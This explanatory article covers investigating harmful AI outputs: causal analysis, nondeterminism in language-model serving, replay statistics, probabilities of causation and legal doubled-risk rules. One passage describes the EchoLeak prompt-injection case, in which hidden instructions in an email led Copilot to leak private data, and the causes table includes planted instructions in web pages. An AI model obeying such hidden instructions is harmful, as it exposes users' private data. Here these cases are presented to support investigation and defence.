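# Incident response for AI systems: finding the cause of a harmful or disputed output, and what the cause means for liability and repair

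## What an investigation has to establish about a model's output

Incident response for AI systems means finding out what a system produced after a harmful or disputed output, stopping further harm, looking for the cause, and repairing both the damage and the system. Much of the practice comes from computer security and from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

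Most incidents covered here involve language models, which are programs that generate text, and products that companies build on them. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* offers it to users. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In an example from Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), an insurance company runs a customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. If that chatbot gives bad advice, the cause determines which repair will work and largely determines who pays.

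### One wrong answer, five possible causes

Suppose a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot on a pharmacy's website whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot replies that she can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She takes both for a week and ends up in hospital. The pharmacy has a copy of the reply, but at least five different causes could have produced it.

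| Cause | What happened | Who answers for it first | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | The chatbot looked up a pharmacy leaflet that lacks the current warning | The pharmacy, which maintains the leaflets | Replace the leaflet and check the others |
| Bad system prompt | The standing instructions in front of every customer's question demand short, reassuring answers | Whoever wrote them: the pharmacy or its software supplier | Rewrite the instructions and test again |
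| Training | The model learned a false or incomplete account of the two drugs | The developer | Retrain the model; until then, block questions about drug interactions |
| Fault in the serving system | The software that runs the model corrupted the calculation, and an unlikely word came out | Whoever runs the servers: the developer or a cloud company | Fix the software and leave the model alone |
| Planted text | A stranger hid a false claim or an instruction in a web page that the chatbot reads | The stranger, and perhaps the pharmacy for trusting the page | Cut off the page, filter incoming text, narrow what the chatbot can read |

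If the error was in the leaflet but the pharmacy rewrites its instructions instead, the model will probably repeat the wrong advice in different words. More than one row can apply, since cautious instructions might have led the model to catch the leaflet's error.

Often nobody can tell which row applies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a closed session in London in December 2025, where 36 experts discussed serious incidents. They found that developers know how the model behaves but rarely see what happens to users, while deployers see the users but know little about the model. Confidentiality clauses usually keep each from seeing the other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other.

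### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, including the system prompt, the question, any documents the software has fetched, and the answer up to that point. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling*.

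A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the chatbot's answer can begin only with "No", at probability 0.9, or "Yes", at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, one customer in ten gets the dangerous "Yes". At 0.5 it is one in 82, and at 2 it is one in four. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, although small numerical differences between runs can still change the result.

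So a log of one answer records only one of the answers the model could have given. If an engineer asks the same question the next morning and gets a correct reply, the customer may still be telling the truth, and the fault may still be there. In several rows of the table, an investigator could point to a particular leaflet, instruction or bug. Microsoft's security team therefore makes too strong a general claim when it argues, in the blog post *Incident response for AI*, that the root cause of an AI incident is a probability distribution and no longer a line of code. The team is more convincing when it warns that an investigation may narrow down the *contributing factors*, the conditions that made the incident possible or more likely, without isolating one defect. A *root cause* is a contributing factor whose removal prevents the same kind of incident from recurring. An incident may have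 several root causes, or none that anyone can find.

### The questions and the evidence for each

- What exactly did the system output? The stored response settles this. A screenshot helps, but it usually leaves out the earlier conversation and anything a filter removed.
- Which version produced it, and with what settings? This takes the exact model version, the temperature, the random seed if there was one, and a dated list of recent changes.
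- From what input? The user's question is a small part of it. The investigator also needs the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, and every document or web page that the software passed to the model, as it stood at the time.
- Why did that input lead to that output? Change records and any reasoning text suggest hypotheses. Testing them means running the system again, often with one component missing, such as a line of the prompt, to see whether the behaviour stops. Engineers call this *ablation*.
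- How often does it happen? Repeated runs of the same prompt give a rate, and a search of the logs shows how many other customers got similar advice.
- Who suffered harm, and through what steps? Here the evidence lies mostly outside the computer, in medical records, receipts and witnesses.

Hoffmann calls the events between deployment and injury the "chain of harm", and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the injury. She distinguishes six mechanisms of harm, based on more than 200 incidents. Three involve intent: systems built to do harm, misuse by users, and attacks on the system. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, where a working system does damage because somebody put it in the wrong setting. An investigator who looks only for a malfunction will miss some of these mechanisms,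 and each needs a different remedy.

In one of her cases, a testing organisation used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English exams on behalf of UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers should have found that figure absurd, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on their findings. Improving the software would not have fixed the weak human review.

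### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a more detailed scheme for answering the "why" question. They wrote it for *agents*, models that use tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps, but most of it also applies to chatbots. They based it on the "human factors" tradition in aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through the conditions of the flight and its supervision to the airline's organisation. They trace AI incidents in the same way and sort the causes into three groups.

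*System factors* stay the same whatever the user does, and can cause a whole class of failures. Ezell and colleagues list four kinds: the training and feedback data, the learning methods developers use to adjust the model, the system prompt, and the *scaffolding*, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its output to tools, and filters both. As an example of a problem with feedback data, people who rate answers may reward agreeable ones over correct ones.

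*Contextual factors* are specific to a deployment or occasion. The task may be vague, contradict another instruction or allow too little time. A tool may be broken or unavailable, or may give the agent far more access than the job needs. Information may be missing, false or planted. In one of their examples, a customer support agent normally gives good recommendations because it looks up the customer's past orders. When a limit on requests blocks the look-up, the same agent gives generic advice instead.

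*Cognitive errors*, the factors closest to the harm, are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. Ezell and colleagues illustrate all four with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It may overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or miss that a subscription requires automatic repeat billing (understanding). It may build its own card form when the payment company supplies a safer one (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (execution). The terms describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. Much of the evidence for these errors comes from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, but that text does not always reflect the process that led to the action.

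The scheme fits the pharmacy case unevenly. The leaflet and the planted text are contextual factors, while the prompt, the training and the missing filter that let the planted text through are system factors. The serving fault doesn't clearly fit anywhere, because none of the four kinds of system factor covers the software that computes and samples the probabilities, though the list is expressly open to additions. The cognitive error would look much the same in all five rows, since the chatbot failed to flag a dangerous combination in each, and in a case this simple that label describes the failure more than it explains it.

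Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur. Their example is the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training. It is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. Their list also puts system prompts in both categories, counting a prompt that encourages bad behaviour as a system factor and a conflict between that prompt and the user's request as a contextual one. They advise choosing whichever category points to a repair, or using both. This helps an investigator looking for hypotheses but is less suitable for compiling statistics, because two careful people could classify the same incident differently.

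To test the hypotheses, they ask developers and deployers for three kinds of information.

An investigator first needs activity logs of every component's inputs and outputs, to see whether the model, a filter or a piece of connecting code introduced the error. These logs may be deleted before anyone complains. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules, so a patient who complains after six weeks may find no record. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Microsoft warns that privacy defaults in general can leave investigators without records, and advises companies to settle the trade-off between privacy and logging before an incident, because it is no easier to settle afterwards.

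Investigators next need system documentation and access. This includes the exact version and settings, a log of changes to the training data and code, and, in severe cases, access to the model in the same running environment so that they can replay the event. Finally, they need information about tools, including what each tool allowed the agent to do, who gave it the credentials, any errors, and the tool's state before and after. Logs can miss some of this. For example, snapshots of an agent's browser may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

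Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an attacker could make Copilot give away private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public record is enough to identify a factor in each group: weak filters, a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read, and a model that followed the hidden instructions. It doesn't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or distinguished it and complied anyway. The two failures may call for different repairs, and investigators could tell them apart only with the logs, the reasoning text and the records of the fix.

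### Responding while the evidence is still there

The usual order is to detect the problem, contain it, preserve the evidence, investigate, notify the people and authorities concerned, and repair. Several steps overlap.

Detecting incidents often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas and miscalculated them for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained for a long time, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

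Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation. In its scheme, responders use the first hour to block known bad inputs, restrict access or turn off a feature. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the blocks. They then repair the source of the problem, for example by changing the model or a filter, which can take longer. They keep monitoring the system after the repair because its answers vary, so one successful test is little evidence that the problem is fixed.

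Containing an incident quickly can destroy evidence. The fastest fix for a bad update is a *rollback* to the previous version, which removes the system that investigators need to study. DZone's *AI incident response runbook* tells engineers to save the prompts, configuration, sampling settings and session logs (and the model, if they host it themselves) before they roll anything back. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises responders to secure the record before a favoured explanation becomes the official account, and to keep what they observed separate from what they think it means. According to Standard Intelligence's *Incident response*, a vendor's guide, the European Union's AI Act forbids companies to alter a system in ways that could affect a later study of causes before they have told the authorities.

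Responders can usually stop the harm and preserve the evidence by copying the faulty system, taking the original away from users, and studying the copy in isolation. This works well for a prompt or a leaflet, but less well for the other possible causes in the pharmacy case, because the pharmacy cannot copy a model hosted on somebody else's servers, and nobody can preserve the traffic and hardware conditions of a particular afternoon. If people are still getting dangerous advice, stopping it has to come first, even if some evidence is lost.

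The last step, *remediation*, covers compensation for the harm and changes to the system. Many organisations also write a *postmortem*, an account of what happened, why, and what will change.

### What organisations are known to do

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of public responses so far. It draws on 9,705 entries from three public repositories (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor), with one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted every action that the article said was taken after the incident. It then assigned up to five labels from a list of 32 to each of the 6,893 entries that yielded usable results.

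"Incident Investigation" was the most frequent label in all three repositories, applied to 2,250 entries, about a third of those classified. Depending on the repository, 33% to 45% of entries involved courts, police or regulators, 20% to 25% involved a restriction on the system or its use, and only 3% to 4% involved outright denial or avoidance.

Journalists report lawsuits and public promises, but they rarely write about a company that keeps quiet, and engineers make many repairs out of sight. News coverage therefore can't establish that companies usually investigate and seldom deny. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this. They also counted announced actions together with completed ones, kept incidents that appear in more than one repository, and did not try to measure whether any response worked.

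The labels are loose. Neither the model nor the two people who checked its work saw the definitions behind the label names, so "investigation" may well include investigations by the police or a regulator. On a sample of 300 entries, 66% of the labels used by either person were used by both. The model's overlap with each of them was higher, at 76% and 81%, which is more reassuring about the model's consistency than about the categories. The survey is decent evidence that investigations are often announced, but it cannot show how many of them found a cause.

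Part of the difficulty, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is that official definitions disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Nobody has also settled whether a failure that recurs a thousand times is one incident or a thousand. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI. Existing and proposed report forms differ most in how they cover causes. The European Commission asks open questions, such as what went wrong and what the likely cause is, while the OECD offers detailed categories from the start. Sidhu and colleagues also read the public safety policies of eleven AI developers, and about half described a dedicated process for incident response and investigation.

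Under a proposed common report form, the reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and an incident number links the three. The reporter also states whether each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage are known, estimated or unknown. One field is for the system's observable behaviour, without causal explanations. Suspected factors go in a separate field, which covers organisational and governance failures as well as technical ones and allows "unknown" as an answer. The reporter can describe several systems if more than one played a part.

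The form's best feature is that it separates behaviour from explanation, because early guesses about AI failures can easily be wrong. But it has no dedicated fields for the exact prompt and output, the sampling settings, or how often the failure recurs on repeated runs. Under the accompanying monitoring guidelines, companies should record inputs, outputs and configuration, but the pharmacy could complete the whole form without giving an investigator enough information to reproduce the event.

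### The lawyer's questions

The customer's lawyer, unlike the engineer, asks whether the pharmacy or the developer owed the customer a *duty* to take care, and whether it *breached* that duty by doing less than a reasonable business would, for instance by never checking its leaflets. In product liability law, the question is usually whether the product had a *defect*, roughly a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the maker may be liable even if it was careful. To prove cause under the *but-for* test, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or the defect. *Foreseeability* means that a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have seen this kind of harm coming, and *damage* is the loss that the law will compensate.

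In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how English law handles these questions when the harm is unintended. The statement does not bind the courts. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises its position on causation. A person is usually liable only for loss that would not have arisen but for their conduct, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. Harm from an AI that acts autonomously can lead to liability unless the harm was unforeseeable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce also holds that a business cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false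 information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

On this view, the pharmacy has little defence if its own leaflet was out of date. If a stranger planted the text, the question is whether the pharmacy should have guarded against that.

In the customer's case, the but-for test requires both that the chatbot would not have given the wrong answer without the old leaflet and that she would not have taken the ibuprofen without that answer. Logs can help establish the first, but even perfect logs are almost no help with the second. If she had already been taking ibuprofen with her warfarin for years, the pharmacy would still need to replace the leaflet, but she might well lose her case.

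## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and what that does to proof of cause

Under the but-for test, the pharmacy's customer has to show that the chatbot would not have given the wrong answer without the old leaflet. With most software, an engineer could check this by removing the leaflet and asking again. But one correct answer from a language model proves very little, because random sampling can change the answer when nothing else has changed. Answers also vary at a temperature of zero, where the software makes no random draws.

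### Eighty answers to one question

The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers there sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

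All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. That split alone would produce only two versions, so most of the variety must have come from later splits.

The researchers then changed the software so that other users' traffic could no longer affect the arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The reproducible version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after one improvement. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence of how much other answers vary. The result after the fix is much stronger evidence because it shows what caused the variation.

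### How rounding changes a word

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time. When Thinking Machines Lab shuffled and added eight numbers that should sum to zero, it got 102 different totals, all tiny.

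Thinking Machines Lab argues that random timing inside graphics chips (GPUs) mostly doesn't explain why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit. Many engineers blamed GPUs because their many cores work in parallel, and a total would vary at random if the chip added up the cores' results in whatever order they finished.

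The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core can add up one sum from start to finish. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so the last digits differ. No information leaks from one user to another, but the calculation is affected by how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no user can see or control.

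Batch size is the main source of variation, but not the only one. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on verifying such systems, lists others: the server may process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored work from an earlier request, or predict several tokens ahead and then check them. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs matter too.

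Usually none of this changes a word, because the most likely token is much more likely than the next. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. A switch between "Queens" and "New York City" doesn't matter, but a switch between "usually" and "never" in an answer about warfarin would. The risk is greater in models that write a long chain of thought before answering, since a small early difference can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion.

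At higher temperatures, the system also samples tokens randomly by design. Engineers can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. But if the probabilities shift slightly between runs, a draw close to the boundary between two tokens can still select a different token. *CoRun* (2026) notes that outputs can differ even when users fix both the sampling settings and the seed.

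### Reproducible serving in 2025 and 2026

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, so that every sum runs in the same order regardless of the batch. The hardest case was attention, the operation in which the model weights earlier tokens. Ordinary software divides those tokens into as many parts as will keep the GPU's cores busy, for example four parts of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The rewritten kernel instead uses parts of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

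SGLang and vLLM, the two open-source programs that feature in most of this research, both adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), however, a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why deterministic inference was, in January 2026, "largely confined to debugging and verification".

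Most later work tries to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing any part that differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* pads batches to a constant shape so that it can keep most of the ordinary fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for one protected request and uses the standard kernels throughout.

The lowest figures for the slowdown from making outputs reproducible come from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that many fast kernels are reproducible on their own, and that differences arise when the software picks a different kernel for a different batch. Their system fixes those choices in advance. On two models running across four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. They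 also found that, with SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%.

An overhead of 4% to 17% seems acceptable for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. But Detent was a new research system in November 2026, and the batch could still affect the answer under both programs' standard settings. A company can switch on a deterministic mode if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but a pharmacy that buys answers from a developer can't, because the developer controls the servers. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab described nearly all such hosted services as nondeterministic.

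The mode also has to be on when the model produces the harmful reply. An engineer who switches it on afterwards will get the same answer every time, but that may well be a correct answer rather than the harmful one.

### What an exact replay needs

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of six things. Their formula doubles as a list of what somebody has to store:

- the exact prompt, with everything that the software added to the user's question
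- the random seed, along with the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens
- the model's weights and code
- the deployment, meaning the exact build of the serving software, the type of GPU, and how the software divides the model among several of them
- any kernel settings that the operator fixed in advance
- the state of the batch: which requests ran alongside this one, its position among them, and how much of the prompt came from stored work

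An agent adds one more item, the reply from every tool it used, because a web page may read differently the next day.

The pharmacy can log the prompt and perhaps the seed. Only the company that runs the servers can keep the rest, and it would have to keep retired model versions and old software for as long as a customer might sue. The batch is the most awkward to record because it changes as other requests arrive and finish, and a complete record would include other people's messages. Investigators don't need that record if the company uses batch-invariant serving.

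An exact replay confirms that a logged reply is genuine and lets investigators change one thing at a time from a fixed starting point. However, the stored reply is better evidence of what the customer saw, and it costs far less to keep.

### What a failed replay shows

Most investigators will have to settle for repeated runs. If each run independently produces a harmful reply with probability p, the chance that n runs produce none is (1 − p)^n.

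| True rate of the harmful reply | Chance that 100 replays show none | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

If the chatbot gives the dangerous advice once in 1,000 times, a company that replays the question 100 times will probably see nothing wrong. Its engineers can conclude that the rate is likely to be below about 3%, but not that the customer invented the reply. If a million people asked similar questions, about a thousand would get bad answers. Even at the higher rate in the Feynman experiment, where "New York City" turned up 8 times in 1,000, someone who ran the prompt 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of missing it.

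These figures assume that the runs are independent, which can be badly wrong at a temperature of zero. An engineer who replays the question 3,000 times on an idle test machine may be running the same batch size every time. All 3,000 answers will then agree, but they count as only one trial. To learn how the model behaves when the system is busy, the engineer has to reproduce the range of loads that customers encounter, or at least sample from it.

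A successful replay also has limits. If the dangerous answer turns up on the 1,400th attempt, that shows the system can produce it, but investigators need the logs to establish whether this customer received it on that day.

An investigator with access to the model can sometimes save time by feeding in the conversation up to the critical word and reading off the probability of each possible next token, instead of rerunning the prompt until a rare one appears. This works well when the harm depends on a single "yes" or "no", but less well when hundreds of different wordings would all be dangerous, because the investigator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

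Comparing two versions of a system takes even more runs. Suppose engineers suspect that a line in the system prompt raises the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 3 in 1,000. If they are right, 3,000 runs of each version should produce about 3 harmful replies without the line and 9 with it. But if the line made no difference, the 12 harmful replies would still split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in seven. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers need roughly 8,000 runs of each version.

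### How likely it is that the fault caused this reply

Suppose the engineers establish that a fault in the serving system, comparable to the sampling bug that affected Claude in 2025, raises the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 3 in 1,000. A customer who received a harmful reply from the faulty system might have received one even without the fault.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what such rates can say about a single case. They define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the fault, given that both the fault and the harm did occur. This is the but-for test in the form of a number. Write r1 for the rate of harm with the fault and r0 for the rate without it. If nothing else distinguishes the people who met the fault from those who didn't, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two bounds:

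max(0, r1 − r0) / r1 ≤ PN ≤ min(r1, 1 − r0) / r1

Here the lower bound is (3 − 1)/3, or 67%, and the upper bound is 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions.

The range exists because the rates don't show which conversations went wrong. Suppose 1,000 conversations were each run both with the fault and without it, and three went wrong with the fault and one without it. The rates would be the same whether or not that one conversation was among the three. If it was, the fault caused two of the three harmful replies, or 67%. If it wasn't, the fault prevented harm in that conversation and caused all three harmful replies, or 100%.

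The 67% is therefore exact only if the fault never prevents a harmful reply, a condition that Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. This assumption is sensible for some toxic chemicals but doubtful for a language model, because a fault that corrupts the occasional token will sometimes prevent a harmful reply as well as cause one. The true figure is then above 67%, so a claimant can still rely on 67% as a lower bound.

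The claimant must also meet the other condition, that nothing else distinguishes the people exposed to the fault. Statisticians call a violation of this condition *confounding*. Suppose half of the pharmacy's questions go to a faulty server, which gives 3 harmful replies in 1,000, and half go to a healthy one, which gives 1 in 1,000. If the condition holds, the probability that the fault caused a given harmful reply is at least (3 − 1)/3, or 67%. But suppose the software tends to send long conversations to the faulty server, and long conversations go wrong more often on any server. When engineers rerun the faulty server's questions on the healthy one, they find 2 harmful replies in 1,000. The lower bound is then (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, and the claimant can no longer show from these rates alone that the fault was more likely than not the cause.

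Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer can argue that the drug explains only 2 of every 16 deaths, or 12.5%. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. Together, the two sets of figures show that the drug killed both of the users who died, even though the second set alone seems to favour the drug. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among non-users account for that whole number, so none of the users would have died without the drug.

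Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but their example shows why investigators of AI incidents should collect both logs of what happened to real users and controlled reruns of the same requests. Without an assumption about confounding, neither kind of evidence alone puts any limit on the probability of necessity. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends the exact bounds to causes and outcomes with more than two values, so investigators could compare several model versions, or grade replies as safe, misleading or dangerous.

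### The courts' doubled-risk rule

Courts have dealt with the same arithmetic for decades in cases about drugs, vaccines and chemicals. They usually use the *relative risk* (RR), the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2. That threshold matters because a claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that the defendant's act more probably than not caused the harm. A fault that triples the rate of harmful replies (RR = 3) would meet this test, but one that raises it by 80% (RR = 1.8) would not.

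Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of rulings on a lawyer's blog, quotes an early statement of the rule that a suspected cause must more than double the likelihood of harm. The statement comes from *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disease that followed swine flu vaccination. In 1994 the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges, set out the same threshold, and defence lawyers quickly took it up, according to Schachtman Law. The next year, the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995) against families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the likelihood of the defects, and none of their statistical experts claimed that it did.

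Much of the criticism concerns what courts do with a relative risk below 2. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, points out that 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on the probability of causation, so a low relative risk cannot show that the exposure was probably not the cause. He adds that an exposure can cause a disease in somebody who would have developed it anyway by another route. That person loses under a strict but-for test. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that courts also count an exposure as a cause if it only brought the disease forward, which the excess fraction doesn't measure.

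Averages can also hide differences in individual risk. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching text for law students, shows that a relative risk of 1.5 may mean a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and almost no added risk for the rest. It also explains that if everybody sues, a strict rule lets every claimant win at a relative risk of 3, including the third whose disease may have had nothing to do with the exposure. At 1.8, every claimant loses, although the exposure explains 44% of the cases.

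*Estate of George v. Vermont League of Cities and Towns* (2010) divided the judges on this point. A firefighter had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after 36 years with the Burlington fire department. An analysis that pooled eight studies put firefighters' relative risk at 1.51. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the family's experts and accepted a relative risk of 2 as a helpful benchmark. Chief Justice Reiber dissented. Two of the studies had found relative risks of 5.6 and 3.27, and the doctors had also considered the firefighter's own unusually long service, years without breathing equipment, and type of lymphoma, which is linked to solvents. Reiber thought that the threshold matched the question a jury would have to answer, and that judges should not have used it to keep evidence from the jury.

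Other appeals courts have refused to treat the threshold as decisive. Schachtman Law's list includes the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which the Third Circuit rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis. Schachtman Law still defends the rule. It argues that a claimant who says the average hides a high-risk group has to produce data on that group, and that the same test then applies to that group's relative risk.

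That reply is more persuasive for language models than for chemicals. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison, so they mostly observe exposures they don't control. Engineers can run the customer's own conversation thousands of times with the fault and without it, which deals with the problem of averages and most of the confounding. But they can't rerun the customer's decision, so ordinary evidence is still needed to show whether she would have taken the ibuprofen anyway.

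### Replaying with the same random draws

Clean reruns of the logged conversation without the suspected fault don't prove that the fault caused the harm. Suppose the harmful output occurs in 3 of 1,000 runs with the fault and 1 of 1,000 without it. Removing the fault would give 999 clean reruns out of 1,000, but that doesn't make it 99.9% certain that the fault was the cause. If the fault had no effect and the rate stayed at 3 in 1,000, removing it would still give 997 clean reruns, so by the same reasoning any change at all could be blamed. Most reruns are clean because the harmful output is rare and each rerun makes new random draws.

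Resampling measures how often something happens under given conditions, and comparing the rates under two sets of conditions shows the effect of the difference between them. Investigators who later resampled Claude's transcripts were measuring these rates. A *counterfactual* question is narrower, because it is about whether this particular reply would have been different without the fault if the random draws had been the same.

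Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) answer this question in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* by saving the random draws and reusing them. They use the *Gumbel-max* sampling method. For every possible token, the software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so users would notice no difference.

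Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's answer starts with "Yes" with probability 0.1 when it reads the old leaflet and 0.02 when it doesn't. On the day of the incident, the random numbers were 0.2 for "No" and 3.0 for "Yes". With the leaflet, "No" scores −0.11 + 0.2 = 0.09 and "Yes" scores −2.30 + 3.0 = 0.70, so the customer gets the dangerous "Yes". When the investigator removes the leaflet and keeps the same random numbers, "No" scores 0.18 and "Yes" scores −0.91. The answer would have been "No", so on this method the leaflet was a but-for cause. If the random number for "Yes" had been 5.0, this customer would have got "Yes" with or without the leaflet, and the leaflet would not have been a but-for cause.

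Of all the random draws that produce a "Yes" with the leaflet, 80% produce a "No" without it. Fresh reruns without the leaflet would give "No" 98% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that fixing the draws always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. In a lawsuit, the fixed-draw method therefore favors the defendant more than a fresh rerun does. This is right, because the fresh rerun treats changes due to chance as proof that the leaflet caused the answer.

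The 80% matches Tian and Pearl's lower bound for these two rates, (0.1 − 0.02)/0.1, because the Gumbel-max method builds in the no-prevention assumption when there are only two possible tokens. Removing the leaflet can turn a "Yes" into a "No" but never the reverse. The general version of this assumption is *counterfactual stability*. If a token was chosen the first time, another can replace it only if the ratio of the other token's probability to the first token's has risen.

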